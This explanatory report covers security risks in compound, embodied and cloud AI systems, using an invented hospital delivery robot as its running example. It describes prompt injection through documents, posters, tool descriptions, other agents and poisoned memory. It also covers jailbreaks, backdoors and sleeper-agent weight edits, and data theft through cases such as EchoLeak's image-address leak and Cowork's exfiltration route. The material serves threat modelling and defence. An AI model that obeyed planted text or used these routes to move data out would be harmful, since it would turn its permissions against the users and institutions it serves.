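# Security risks of compound, embodied and cloud AI systems

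## What are compound, embodied and cloud AI systems, and why is securing them different from securing a model?

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input into an output. A large language model, for example, takes in text and produces more text. In most products, the model is one part of a larger system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes it as a software component that works alongside sensors, data stores and other parts. Securing such a product means securing the whole system, including parts that have nothing to do with machine learning. Three common kinds of system are compound, embodied and cloud systems.

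### Three overlapping kinds of system

A compound AI system joins one or more models to other software such as databases, tools and filters. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term to a February 2024 post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research blog, in which Zaharia and colleagues argued that the best results increasingly came from combinations of components rather than single models. Chen and colleagues write such a system as a function *f(L, C, D)*, where *L* is the set of language models, *C* the set of other components and *D* the design that connects them. Training a model further does not make it a compound system by this definition, because it adds no other component. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot among compound systems that combine several specialised models with a knowledge database,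 software tools and filters.

In an embodied AI system, a model's output moves a physical machine, such as a robot or one of Waymo's driverless taxis. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides these systems into three layers. The perception layer turns camera and laser readings into a picture of the surroundings, the decision layer turns that picture and an instruction into a goal, and the control layer turns the goal into motor signals. Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into movements.

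A cloud AI system runs its models on a provider's remote machines, which many customers, called tenants, usually share. For example, companies use Amazon Bedrock to send requests to models on Amazon's computers.

A product can be more than one kind of system: Copilot, for example, is both compound and cloud. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, counts a robot's middleware (the software that carries messages between its parts), network and cloud-hosted model as parts of the embodied system, because leaving them out would separate related risks.

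### A hospital delivery robot and its interfaces

An invented but fairly ordinary machine belongs to all three kinds at once. A robot carries medicines and samples around a hospital. Its planner, the model that decides what the robot does next, runs in a provider's cloud, looks things up in a document store and opens doors through a software tool. Data or commands enter and leave at seven places:

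- The user. Nurses and porters type or speak their requests.
- Documents. The store holds floor plans, delivery rules and notices from the wards, and a good many people can add to it.
- Tools. The planner sends a command to the door software and then reads whatever comes back.
- The network. The hospital's wireless network, and beyond it the internet, carries images and requests out and plans in.
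- The cloud host. The provider's machines process every request, possibly next to the programs of other tenants.
- Sensors. Cameras and laser scanners take in whatever is in the corridor, including any poster with writing on it.
- Motors. The control software turns the plan into movement, and the result is a heavy object rolling among patients.

A model used alone has one interface, a text box, and the person who writes the question also reads the answer. The robot has seven interfaces, and five of them (documents, tools, network, cloud host and sensors) can bring in content that the user did not write and may never see.

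*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) introduces notation for tuning compound systems that also helps explain a security risk. Each component *i* computes an output *Y<sub>i</sub> = f<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>; Θ<sub>i</sub>)*, where *Θ<sub>i</sub>* is its settings. Its input *X<sub>i</sub>* is the outputs of all the components currently connected to it, joined together. If component *i* is a language model, then a nurse's request, a ward notice and a reply from the door software all arrive as one run of text, so the least protected source reaches the model through the same input as the most trusted one. Labels can mark where each piece came from, but nothing forces the model to respect them.

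### What a deceived model can do

An attacker who deceives a model that only answers questions can make it give a bad answer. That answer can still hurt someone, for example if a nurse believes a wrong dose, but a person has a chance to doubt it before acting on it. When the model is part of a larger system, often no one checks its output before the system acts on it.

The planner has permission to open doors, and the door software carries out the planner's commands, whoever prompted them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it holds authority on behalf of one party and another party can get it to use that authority. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a real case, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a user's data without the user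 clicking on anything.

The planner may also write to memory. If a false note about where ward 4's deliveries should go gets into the robot's records, the planner will still treat it as fact the next day, after the conversation that produced it has ended.

An attacker can exploit shared hardware without deceiving the model. Another tenant on the same machine might learn something from how long the model's computations take, or disturb the memory it shares with the model. If the same model ran on the hospital's own computer, there would be no other tenant.

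Ma and colleagues contrast text, which people can usually correct or ignore, with a robot's physical actions, which may be irreversible. They also argue that a plan can make sense in words and still be dangerous, because language leaves out friction, force and timing. If they are right, making a planner impossible to deceive would not be enough to make the robot safe. Attackers can also deceive a robot without using words. *ANNIE* (2025) studies attacks on robots in which a vision-language-action model turns altered sensor input directly into unsafe movement.

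### Basic concepts of security

Security specialists usually try to protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret (which patient receives which drug). Integrity means data and behaviour stay as their owners intend (the robot goes where the nurse sent it). Availability means the system works when people need it. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (CISA, 2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines an attack as an attempt to compromise one of these three or to gain unauthorised access. For generative AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds misuse as a fourth aim of attackers. Misuse means getting a system to do what its owner has tried to prevent, such as producing harmful instructions.

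A vulnerability is a weakness, and an attack is an attempt to exploit one. A door-control tool that accepts any command is vulnerable even if nobody abuses it. The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can act on a system directly. NIST's glossary entry *attack surface* includes points where an attacker can enter a system, affect it or extract data from it, so an interface that only sends data out also counts.

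A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to a model, is normally trusted. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) explains that attackers may be able to shape what users type, what tools return and what retrieved documents contain, so all three count as untrusted. Drawing on several vendors' documents, Damianakis and Psounis give the developer's prompt high authority, the user's message medium authority, and web pages, documents and tool outputs none. This ranking is not a standard, and vendors differ on details. The robot has a second boundary, between the planner and the door tool, that is easier to overlook. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating the model itself as an untrusted component, which would mean checking its commands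 before any door opens.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues attribute it to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions in language models. They compare it with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. NCSC warns against relying on this comparison. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no built-in distinction between the two, and the available remedies only add one on top. NCSC's warning seems the safer guide for designers, since it rules out waiting for a complete fix.

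A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Writers often confuse it with prompt injection, and those who separate the two draw the line differently. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes them by the attacker's objective, and notes that the jailbreaker is typically the user. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and its target, the model's safety training, but define an injection by its method, overriding someone else's instructions. By their definitions, an attack can be either or both. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model that has no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions from anyone else to override. Making a shop's support assistant recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, since safety training doesn't forbid it. For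 the hospital, the important difference is who the victim is. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but when a planted ward notice redirects the robot, the nurse who sent the robot is among the victims.

Some attacks contain no instruction. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads it. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known case from 2013, a photograph of a school bus that a model labelled an ostrich after researchers added faint noise. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model before deployment and later activates with a trigger. Their example is a model that read stop signs correctly but reported a speed limit when a stop sign had a yellow square on it. Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

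Retrieval means fetching documents from a store and adding them to a model's input before it answers. In the usual method, described by Chen and colleagues, software cuts the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, then gives the model the question and the chunks whose vectors point in the direction most similar to the question's. This method selects chunks for relevance without checking whether they are truthful, so anyone who can add a document on the right subject has a fair chance of getting it in front of the model.

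A safety filter, or guardrail, is a separate model or program that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. *Cascade* (Banerjee et al.) describes filters that are language models and return a single verdict, safe or unsafe. Such a filter can make mistakes like any other model, and it runs on software and hardware that an attacker may be able to reach.

Cloud providers keep tenants apart mainly with virtual machines and containers. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical machine among several virtual machines. A container is lighter. It isolates a program and its files but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware, with the other containers on that host. A flaw in the kernel can therefore expose all of them.

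### Three layers, and where systems fail

*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the technology stack behind a system's external interfaces into three layers.

| Layer | What belongs to it | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Models, knowledge databases and the tools that models call | The planner, the document store, the door tool |
| Software | Frameworks for joining models to other parts (LangChain), packages for building models (PyTorch), libraries that drive the hardware (cuDNN) | The code that connects planner, store and tool, and everything that code imports |
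| Hardware | Processors, memory and network components | The provider's servers, the robot's onboard computer |

Their example of why the layers belong together involves all three. Hostile text reaches a model and triggers a bug in a software library. The bug makes the computer access the same rows of memory repeatedly, which can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. If those rows hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, the model begins to misclassify its inputs. This is a sketch of a possible attack, not an experimental result. A defender who monitored only the model's inputs and outputs would notice a strange answer but have little idea what caused it.

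The scheme fits a data centre better than a robot in a hospital corridor. It does not cover a poster in front of the robot's camera or a wet floor under its wheels, so an analysis of the robot must also include its surroundings and the perception and control layers described by Ma and colleagues.

RAND, an American research organisation, starts from failures instead of layers. Its page *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, part of the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (2026) by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, lists six places where high-risk AI systems fail:

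- data inputs and retrieval paths, such as a tampered document in the store;
- tools and code execution, such as a door tool that trusts every command from the planner;
- orchestration and "glue code", the code that joins the parts, when it lets unsafe steps follow one another or keeps harmful content in memory;
- model access and identity, such as a password that several services share, or missing logs;
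- the hosting environment, such as a badly configured container;
- output handling, when a program passes the model's text on without checking it.

RAND writes of the glue code that "Most real-world failures originate here", but it gives no count of failures, so this is an expert judgement, not a measurement. Smith and Ingram similarly write that, for an attacker who already has access to the computers, ordinary cyber attacks are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. Another RAND study, *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI and finds most of them fundamentally unlike traditional software flaws. This doesn't contradict the claim about glue code, because the study counts kinds of vulnerability regardless of how common each one is.

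The judgement about glue code is at least easy to believe in the robot's case. The planner proposes a door and the tool opens it, and both can work as designed while the wrong door opens. The code between them has to check whether this delivery needs that door, and it does so only if a programmer thought to add the check.

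## Who are the attackers, and what must each of them already have?

Whether programmers add a check on the planner's door commands depends partly on who they think might be behind those commands. A threat model is a written statement of what needs protecting, who might attack it, what access they have and whom the defenders trust. In research on attacks, access is the first thing to look for, because an attack that requires a copy of the model's weights may work every time in a laboratory and still be useless to a hospital visitor who has only a poster.

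### Four levels of access

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), whose survey is also the source of the three layers of the technology stack, describe four levels of access and rank them from least to most severe.

| Access | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change | Where the risk arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote software | The system's answers, and any secrets a prompt can draw out | The inputs, and sometimes the speed, by competing for resources | Cloud applications that outsiders can query |
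| Privileged software | Records of what the machine is running, and data in device drivers | The scheduler, which decides what runs when | Public clouds with a dishonest administrator, or any system with a flaw that gives a user an administrator's rights |
| Digital hardware | Timings and performance counters, which can reveal a model's structure or weights | Bits in memory, through effects such as Rowhammer | Public clouds where an attacker's program shares a machine with the model |
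| Physical hardware | The contents of memory, for example through a debug port | Almost anything on the device | Robots and other devices that run a model on the spot and belong to someone its maker does not trust |

A processor's performance counters tally events such as memory reads. Programmers use them to speed up their code, but the pattern of reads also depends on the number and size of a model's layers.

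The order of the levels is only approximate. A tenant who rents space on the right machine has digital hardware access without any administrator's rights, so an attacker can reach the third level without passing through the second. More access lets an attacker do more, but fewer people have it, and both affect severity. Every nurse and porter can type a strange request to the delivery robot, for example, but far fewer people could get it alone for an hour with a screwdriver. Banerjee and colleagues' 2024 survey notes that a flaw's "blast radius" is wider when a remote attacker can exploit it, and calls for a severity score that counts both the value of the asset and the capability an attacker needs.

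One attacker can also have different access to different parts of the system. Someone who steals the robot has physical access to its onboard computer but can only send queries to the planner, which runs in a remote data centre.

### Assets and parties

The 2024 survey names four kinds of asset that attackers want to steal or spoil:

- Training data, which may include private records. A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in the training set. A poisoning attack adds corrupted examples to it.
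- The model itself, meaning its weights, its architecture and its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). These are expensive to produce, so they are worth stealing, and anyone who can alter the weights can make the model misclassify things.
- The knowledge store. Its contents have to be correct, and the system has to be able to reach them, since otherwise it may answer from stale information.
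- User queries. In a hospital these can name a patient and a drug in the same sentence.

An attack on a robot can also harm the people and objects around it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, the August 2026 survey from Wuhan University, therefore lists physical safety among the things an attacker may target, along with confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Six parties have some access to or control over these assets. The hardware maker could hide a malicious circuit in a chip. The platform owner, usually a cloud provider, controls the machines and often runs several customers' models on one machine to use the hardware fully. The training data owner and the model owner both have secrets in the model. The user supplies the queries. Software developers write the packages that everyone else installs, and a bug in a package can let an attacker in even if its developer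 is honest.

Whether a party on this list can be trusted depends on the deployment. Suppose a company rents cloud machines to run the robot's planner. The company has to trust the cloud provider with the planner's weights, because the provider's administrators control the machines. It has little to fear from the hospital, which only sends requests. The hospital has to trust both the company and the cloud provider with patients' names.

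If the company instead installs the same model on the robot's own computer, the cloud provider is no longer involved, and the patients' names can stay in the building. But the hospital then owns a machine that contains the weights. The model company therefore has to consider its customer a possible thief with physical access, even though the hospital is no less honest than before.

### How an attacker gains more access

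In *Cascade*, their 2026 paper on chained attacks, Banerjee and colleagues reduce the four levels to three types of attacker.

The remote attacker, *T<sub>1</sub>*, can send queries and perhaps add files to the document store, but cannot see the system's components or how they connect. This attacker mostly relies on jailbreaks, prompt injection and membership inference.

The privileged attacker, *T<sub>2</sub>*, controls some part of the system, such as the training data, the document store, the scheduler or the collection of tools that the model can call. An attacker who controls one part does not necessarily control the others.

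The hardware attacker, *T<sub>3</sub>*, can measure or disturb the machine, either by running a program on it or by using equipment such as a device that reads signals on the wires between components.

The paper describes a red-teaming framework, which defenders use to attack their own system before someone else does. Given the system, the attacker's type and the attacker's goal, a language model searches a collection of known attacks for ones that fit. The goal is always to violate one of five properties. Three are the usual confidentiality (*P<sub>1</sub>*), integrity of the components and the connections between them (*P<sub>2</sub>*), and availability (*P<sub>4</sub>*). The other two are safety (*P<sub>3</sub>*), meaning the system produces no harmful or incorrect content, and authorisation (*P<sub>5</sub>*), meaning nobody gains more access than they should have.

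If a remote attacker wants to break *P<sub>3</sub>*, for example, the framework tries jailbreaks first. If a hardware attacker wants to break *P<sub>2</sub>* in a robot, the framework starts with ways of flipping bits in memory.

"Safety" here concerns what the system outputs, but robot engineers use the word more broadly. The Wuhan survey classifies an accidental misperception of an obstacle as a safety failure. If someone made a patch to cause the same misperception, the survey classifies it as a security failure that leads to a safety failure, even though the resulting collision may be identical.

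Attackers often break authorisation as a step towards one of the other goals, because doing so gives them the capabilities of a stronger class of attacker. A remote attacker becomes a privileged one when a software flaw lets them use a crafted query to bypass a database's access controls or gain administrator rights. A privileged attacker becomes a hardware attacker by breaking out of a virtual machine, or by gaining access to performance counters or a clock precise enough to time the processor's memory. A threat model that lists only "remote users" therefore relies on the unstated assumption that none of the software those users can reach has a flaw of this kind.

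The three types do not cover every attacker. The attacker in *Cascade*'s own case study sends ordinary queries, knows how the system's components fit together and runs a program on the same physical machine, but has no administrator rights and never physically touches the hardware. This attacker knows more than *T<sub>1</sub>* and has access to the hardware through that program without being *T<sub>2</sub>*.

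A ward clerk who posts notices to the robot's document store is also hard to classify. The paper assumes that a remote attacker's files cannot affect other tenants. That may be true, but the whole hospital is one tenant, and the planner may retrieve the clerk's notice for any nurse in it. It is therefore safer to list what a particular attacker already has than to choose the closest type.

### Being in the corridor

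Some attackers of robots need no account. The Wuhan survey grades attackers by what they know and what they can access. A black-box attacker can speak to the robot, watch what it does and move objects around it. A grey-box attacker also knows something about the robot's design, and a white-box attacker has the model's weights or training data. A system-level attacker can get at the network, passwords or messages between robots. Physical proximity is a separate requirement. A visitor can hang up a poster to attack the robot without knowing anything about its software, but an expert on another continent would need help to do so, even with a copy of the weights. Being nearby may not be enough, because a printed attack can fail if the robot passes it at the wrong angle or distance, or in the wrong light.

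The survey writes an attack as

*A* = ⟨*B*<sub>0</sub>, *M*, *P*, *E*⟩

where *B*<sub>0</sub> is the first trust boundary that the attacker compromises, *M* is the mechanism, *P* is the path (*B*<sub>1</sub>, …, *B<sub>k</sub>*) along which the effect then spreads, and *E* is the final effect on security. For a planted ward notice, *B*<sub>0</sub> is the document store and *M* is prompt injection. *P* runs through the planner's plan to its command to the door, and *E* is a box of medicines in the wrong room.

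The notation separates an attack's entry point from its technique. "Prompt injection" refers only to a technique. The same injected sentence could reach the planner from a notice, a poster or another robot, and each route would need a different defence. The survey distinguishes twelve possible entry points, from training data to motor control, and classifies every attack by the first one the attacker acts on directly.

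To test this rule, suppose a visitor tapes up a printed sign that tells robots to leave all deliveries at the loading bay. The camera takes a sharp picture and the software reads every word correctly, so nothing in the perception layer has gone wrong. The survey therefore classifies the attack under the physical semantic environment rather than perception, even though the sign came in through the camera. The failure is that the robot treated a true description of the corridor ("there is a sign here that says this") as an order. If the visitor had instead used a pattern that made the camera's software misread a genuine sign, the first compromised boundary would have been the sensors.

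A better camera would help with the misread sign but, if anything, would make the false order easier to read. A filter for malicious text might not catch the order either, because a sentence about the loading bay looks harmless. The robot lacks a rule about which of its decisions a sign may change.

Other cases are less clear. A vision-language-action model goes from image to movement without a separate reading step, so there may be no way to tell whether it read the sign correctly and obeyed it or only reacted to how the sign looked. The survey acknowledges that classifying attacks on such models takes judgement.

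A stolen password causes a different problem. The survey classifies overlapping cases with twelve questions, and the reader stops at the first yes. Suppose an outsider logs in with a nurse's password and sends the robot away. The second question is whether the malicious input came through the authorised user's channel. It did, so the attack counts as one on user instructions. But the principle behind the questions is to classify an attack by what was compromised first, and that was the password, which belongs under the tenth question. The survey allows an attack to have several labels, and a hospital would want both here, because stricter limits on what nurses can request would not prevent the next password theft.

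### The deceived planner as a confused deputy

The threat model also needs to include the planner, even though it is not malicious. This problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output.

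University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe the attack. The compiler has permission to write to the system's billing file because it records how much computing time each customer uses. Customers don't have this permission. An attacker asks the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The operating system allows this because the compiler has permission, and the output overwrites the bills.

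Every check worked as designed. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the system, and it used the system's authority to carry out the customer's request. The episode convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer without a token for the billing file could not have sent anything there.

The planner is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It is allowed to open the pharmacy door, the author of a ward notice is not, and the door software receives a command with the planner's valid credentials. The planner is harder to protect, though, because it receives everything as one run of text. The compiler received the customer's file name as a separate item, so a programmer could write code that treated it differently. This is why David C argues in the NCSC post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection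 (it may be worse)* that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model.

Brauchler (2024), writing for the security company NCC Group, had reached a similar position in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* without using Hardy's term. Brauchler proposed a method called Models-As-Threat-Actors, which treats the model itself as a potential attacker. Designers draw the system, mark the model as hostile and deny it anything they would not give an attacker. Brauchler calls it excessive agency when a model can reach resources beyond those of the user it serves.

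Brauchler gives one example of a factory where a model shuts down production when it judges that lives are in danger. The model might fail to stop the machines, or stop them constantly, either because someone deceived it or because it malfunctioned. Brauchler would keep the model but add fixed checks that can halt production if the model misses conditions already known to be dangerous.

Calling a hijacked model a "threat actor" is slightly misleading, since the aim belongs to whoever wrote the hostile text, but the difference hardly matters for planning. David C's post describes the worst case of a successful injection as whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. The post also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.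 This rule would severely restrict the delivery robot. While reading signs in a public corridor, it would have only a visitor's privileges, so it could not open the pharmacy.

### The delivery robot's threat model

The table below applies all this to the invented robot. The boundaries mostly follow the Wuhan survey but are described in plainer words. The integrator is the firm that joins the planner, store and tools into one system.

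| Attacker | Access needed | First boundary crossed | Worst outcome | Party able to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest member of staff | A login | User instructions | The robot carries controlled drugs to an accomplice | The hospital, by limiting what each role can request |
| Author of a planted notice | Permission to add documents, or a colleague who uploads one | Documents and memory | Deliveries go astray until someone finds the notice | The hospital, as owner of the store |
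| Visitor with a poster | A few minutes in the corridor | Readable surroundings | The robot leaves medicines where the visitor can take them | The integrator, by deciding what a sign may change |
| Visitor who dazzles or fools the sensors | A line of sight to the robot, and some equipment | Sensors | The robot hits a patient | The robot maker |
| Intruder on the wireless network | A network password, or a flaw that replaces one | Network and middleware | False commands reach the motors | The hospital's IT staff and the robot maker |
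| Another cloud tenant | An account, and a place on the same machine | Cloud service | Patients' details leak, or flipped bits corrupt the planner | The cloud provider |
| Cloud administrator | Control of the host machine | Cloud service | Someone reads every request and rewrites plans | The cloud provider |
| Insider at the model company | Permission to change weights or training data | Model supply chain | A backdoor reaches every hospital that uses the model | The model company |
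| Author of a malicious software package | An integrator who installs it | Software supply chain | The package copies requests or takes over the planner's software | The integrator |
| Thief | The robot, and time alone with it | Onboard hardware | Stored passwords open the hospital's network | The robot maker, and the hospital if it cancels the passwords quickly |
| Chip maker | The chip's design or the factory | Hardware supply chain | A hidden circuit leaks or alters data | The chip maker |
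| Deceived planner | Only the permissions it already has | Whichever one the deceiver crossed | Every door it may open is at the attacker's disposal | The integrator and the hospital, who set its permissions |

On its own, the hospital can deal with only the attackers in the first two rows. Against a cloud administrator or a chip maker, it depends largely on its choice of supplier and on contracts, although confidential computing is meant to reduce that dependence in the administrator's case.

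The survey's twelve entry points describe the flow of information through a robot better than the machine itself, and the thief and the chip maker have no obvious place among them. The survey's rule would also leave out the last row, because a deceived planner is never the first thing an attacker compromises. A hospital that listed only entry points might therefore never consider what the door tool should refuse.

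The insider at the model company might need to edit fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how edits this small could give a capable agent hidden malicious behaviour. Microsoft's researchers also found that frontier AI agents can spot such edits in the weights, so the company has some way to check for them.

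### Checking the list against known attacks

A table like this one can list only what its author thought of. Two public catalogues from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, help to fill the gaps. One of them, ATT&CK, records what attackers have done in real intrusions. It sorts their behaviour into tactics, which are their aims at each stage (getting in, for example), and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 227 techniques for ordinary business systems and another 78 for industrial control systems. The robot's owner would probably need the first set for the hospital network and the cloud, and the second for ideas about how the motors could be attacked.

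Banerjee and colleagues' 2024 survey uses ATT&CK to arrange attacks on AI systems by stage. For instance, getting a program onto the same cloud machine as the model comes under initial access, and recording the model's timings under collection. This arrangement shows what each attack requires. If a timing attack requires the attacker to be on the right machine already, a defender can look in the earlier stages for ways of getting there, and perhaps block them.

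MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE created it because traditional security models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The project they describe completed one phase of research with the April 2026 updates and is continuing. It has helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with particular attention to agents. ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, which is useful to a hospital that cannot prepare for everything.

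The two catalogues have begun to overlap. ATT&CK's October version added techniques that target AI, and Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists prompt injection among them.

MITRE (2026) has also tried ATLAS on a real agent, OpenClaw, open-source software that carries out tasks without continuous human oversight. It matched attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence of steps and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. The same exercise on the robot would probably show that the door command is a chokepoint. The dishonest employee, the person who wrote the notice and the visitor with the poster start in different places, but none of them can use the robot to get into a locked room unless the planner sends that command and the door software accepts it.

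## How does hostile text or data get a compound system to misuse its tools?

The delivery robot's planner opens a door by writing text that names a tool and the door, which other software reads before sending the command. Anyone who can influence what the planner writes can therefore influence which doors open, and much of what the planner reads before it writes comes from people the hospital has never checked.

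### From a sentence to an open door

Suppose a nurse asks the robot to take a box to ward 4, and somebody has planted a notice in the document store.

1. The software around the model puts together its input, which consists of the developer's system prompt, a list of tools with their descriptions, and the nurse's request.
2. The model replies with a request to search the document store for ward 4's delivery rules.
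3. The software runs the search and adds the results to the input, including the planted notice.
4. The model processes the whole input again and writes its next step, which may be a command to open a door that the notice mentioned.
5. The software checks that the command has the right format and runs it with the permissions that the hospital gave the planner.

The attack succeeds or fails at step 4. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each new token from a probability distribution

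*p*(*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>t</sub>*)

where *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>t</sub>* are all the tokens so far. Nothing in this expression records who wrote which token. Developers do put markers between the system prompt, the user's message and the tool results, and they train models to give the system prompt more weight. This makes a model less likely to obey a planted notice. But the markers are tokens too, and training only shifts the probabilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds that these systems don't do exactly the same thing every time, so an attack that failed in testing may still work later.

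Ignoring every instruction in a document would protect a model from this attack but make it much less useful. The nurse may well want the robot to follow ward 4's delivery notice, which consists of instructions. Whether the planner should follow the notice depends on who wrote it and what the nurse meant, and the planner often can't determine either from the text alone.

### Five ways in

Web pages and email are the easiest route for an outsider. The attacker writes the page or message and can hide part of it from human readers, for example as white text on a white background, while the model still receives it. AI browsers have a built-in assistant that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. Zenity Labs took over five of them at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. The technology site Notebookcheck reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post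 was enough, without the victim clicking on anything. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes another test in which four of seven AI browsers were vulnerable to attacks that trick the assistant into handing over personal data. The effect of a hostile page normally ends with the session, unless the assistant has already acted or saved something.

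A planted document in a retrieval store works only if its vector is close enough to the question's vector for the search to select it, and its text then moves the model towards the attacker's goal. A document about deliveries to ward 4 has a fair chance of being selected, and it doesn't have to contain an instruction. A false statement that ward 4 has moved to the second floor would send the box to the wrong place, and a filter that looks for commands wouldn't catch it. The document can affect everyone who asks a related question until someone removes it.

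Tools bring in text of their own. Many systems connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop. A client inside the host manages connections to servers, and each server offers tools, data or ready-made prompts. Without a standard, connecting *M* models to *N* data sources can take *M* × *N* separate pieces of code. With a standard, each model and each source needs only one piece, for a total of *M* + *N*.

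The model chooses among tools by reading their descriptions, which server developers write in ordinary language. An attacker who writes a description can include hostile instructions, which can reach the model even if nobody ever uses the tool. Gaire and colleagues also describe servers that imitate trusted ones, and "rug pulls", in which a developer alters a tool after people have installed it. These attacks last as long as the connection to the server.

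A legitimate tool can also return hostile text. Willison's example is the MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone can post a bug report on a public GitHub project, so an agent that reads bug reports through the server also reads whatever an attacker has posted. In this case, the attacker controls only the content of the tool's result, and the effect usually lasts for one session.

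Long-term memory can make an attack last much longer. Many assistants save notes about the user between conversations. Because the assistant writes these notes itself, one planted through an attacker's web page or email looks in later sessions like something the assistant learned in the normal way. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covers a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) plant an instruction in an agent's memory through one tool call, such as reading a crafted email. The instruction does nothing until the user discusses a subject like money, health or identity, and then the agent sends data to the attacker. Few users check their assistant's memory for poisoned entries,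 which remain until someone finds and deletes them.

Finally, an attack can come through another agent. An MCP server can itself be an agent, so one agent's answer can reach another as a tool result. Suppose the hospital also has a scheduling agent that reads email from suppliers. A hostile email could get it to tell the planner that a delivery point has changed. The attacker controls only the email, so the attack depends on the scheduling agent passing on the important part. If it does, the planner receives the message from inside the hospital's own system, whose designers may well have marked such messages as trusted. Gaire and colleagues warn that poisoned content can persist across tools, sessions and agents, so deleting the original email may not end the attack.

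### The three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to send data out.

GitHub's MCP server combined all three in a single tool. It could read public bug reports, read private code, and open pull requests (proposed changes to a project), which could put private data where the attacker could read it.

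Exploiting EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, took several more steps. An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions that read as if they were meant for the employee, which helped them get past Microsoft's filter for injected text. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, retrieval added the email to Copilot's input alongside the company's internal documents. The instructions led Copilot to put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, and the request to that address sent the information out. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. According to Willison, vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves, but nobody does this for people who combine tools from several vendors.

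In principle, removing any one of the three conditions prevents theft. In practice each is hard to remove completely.

An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing, but it also can't answer questions about the user's own files. If untrusted content were removed, an assistant couldn't read email from strangers. Memory complicates both restrictions because the conditions for an attack can arise in different sessions. In the attack Piet and colleagues describe, the agent can read the hostile email weeks before the user mentions anything private, so an audit of each session separately might never find all three conditions together. Designers therefore have to count everything the agent has read since its memory was last cleared.

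The route that stolen data takes out of a system may be the hardest to close. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work, restricts most outgoing network traffic to prevent theft. Breached.Company reports that Cowork launched on 13 January 2026 and that within 48 hours the security company PromptArmor demonstrated complete theft of a user's files. The theft was possible because the restriction left Anthropic's own servers reachable.

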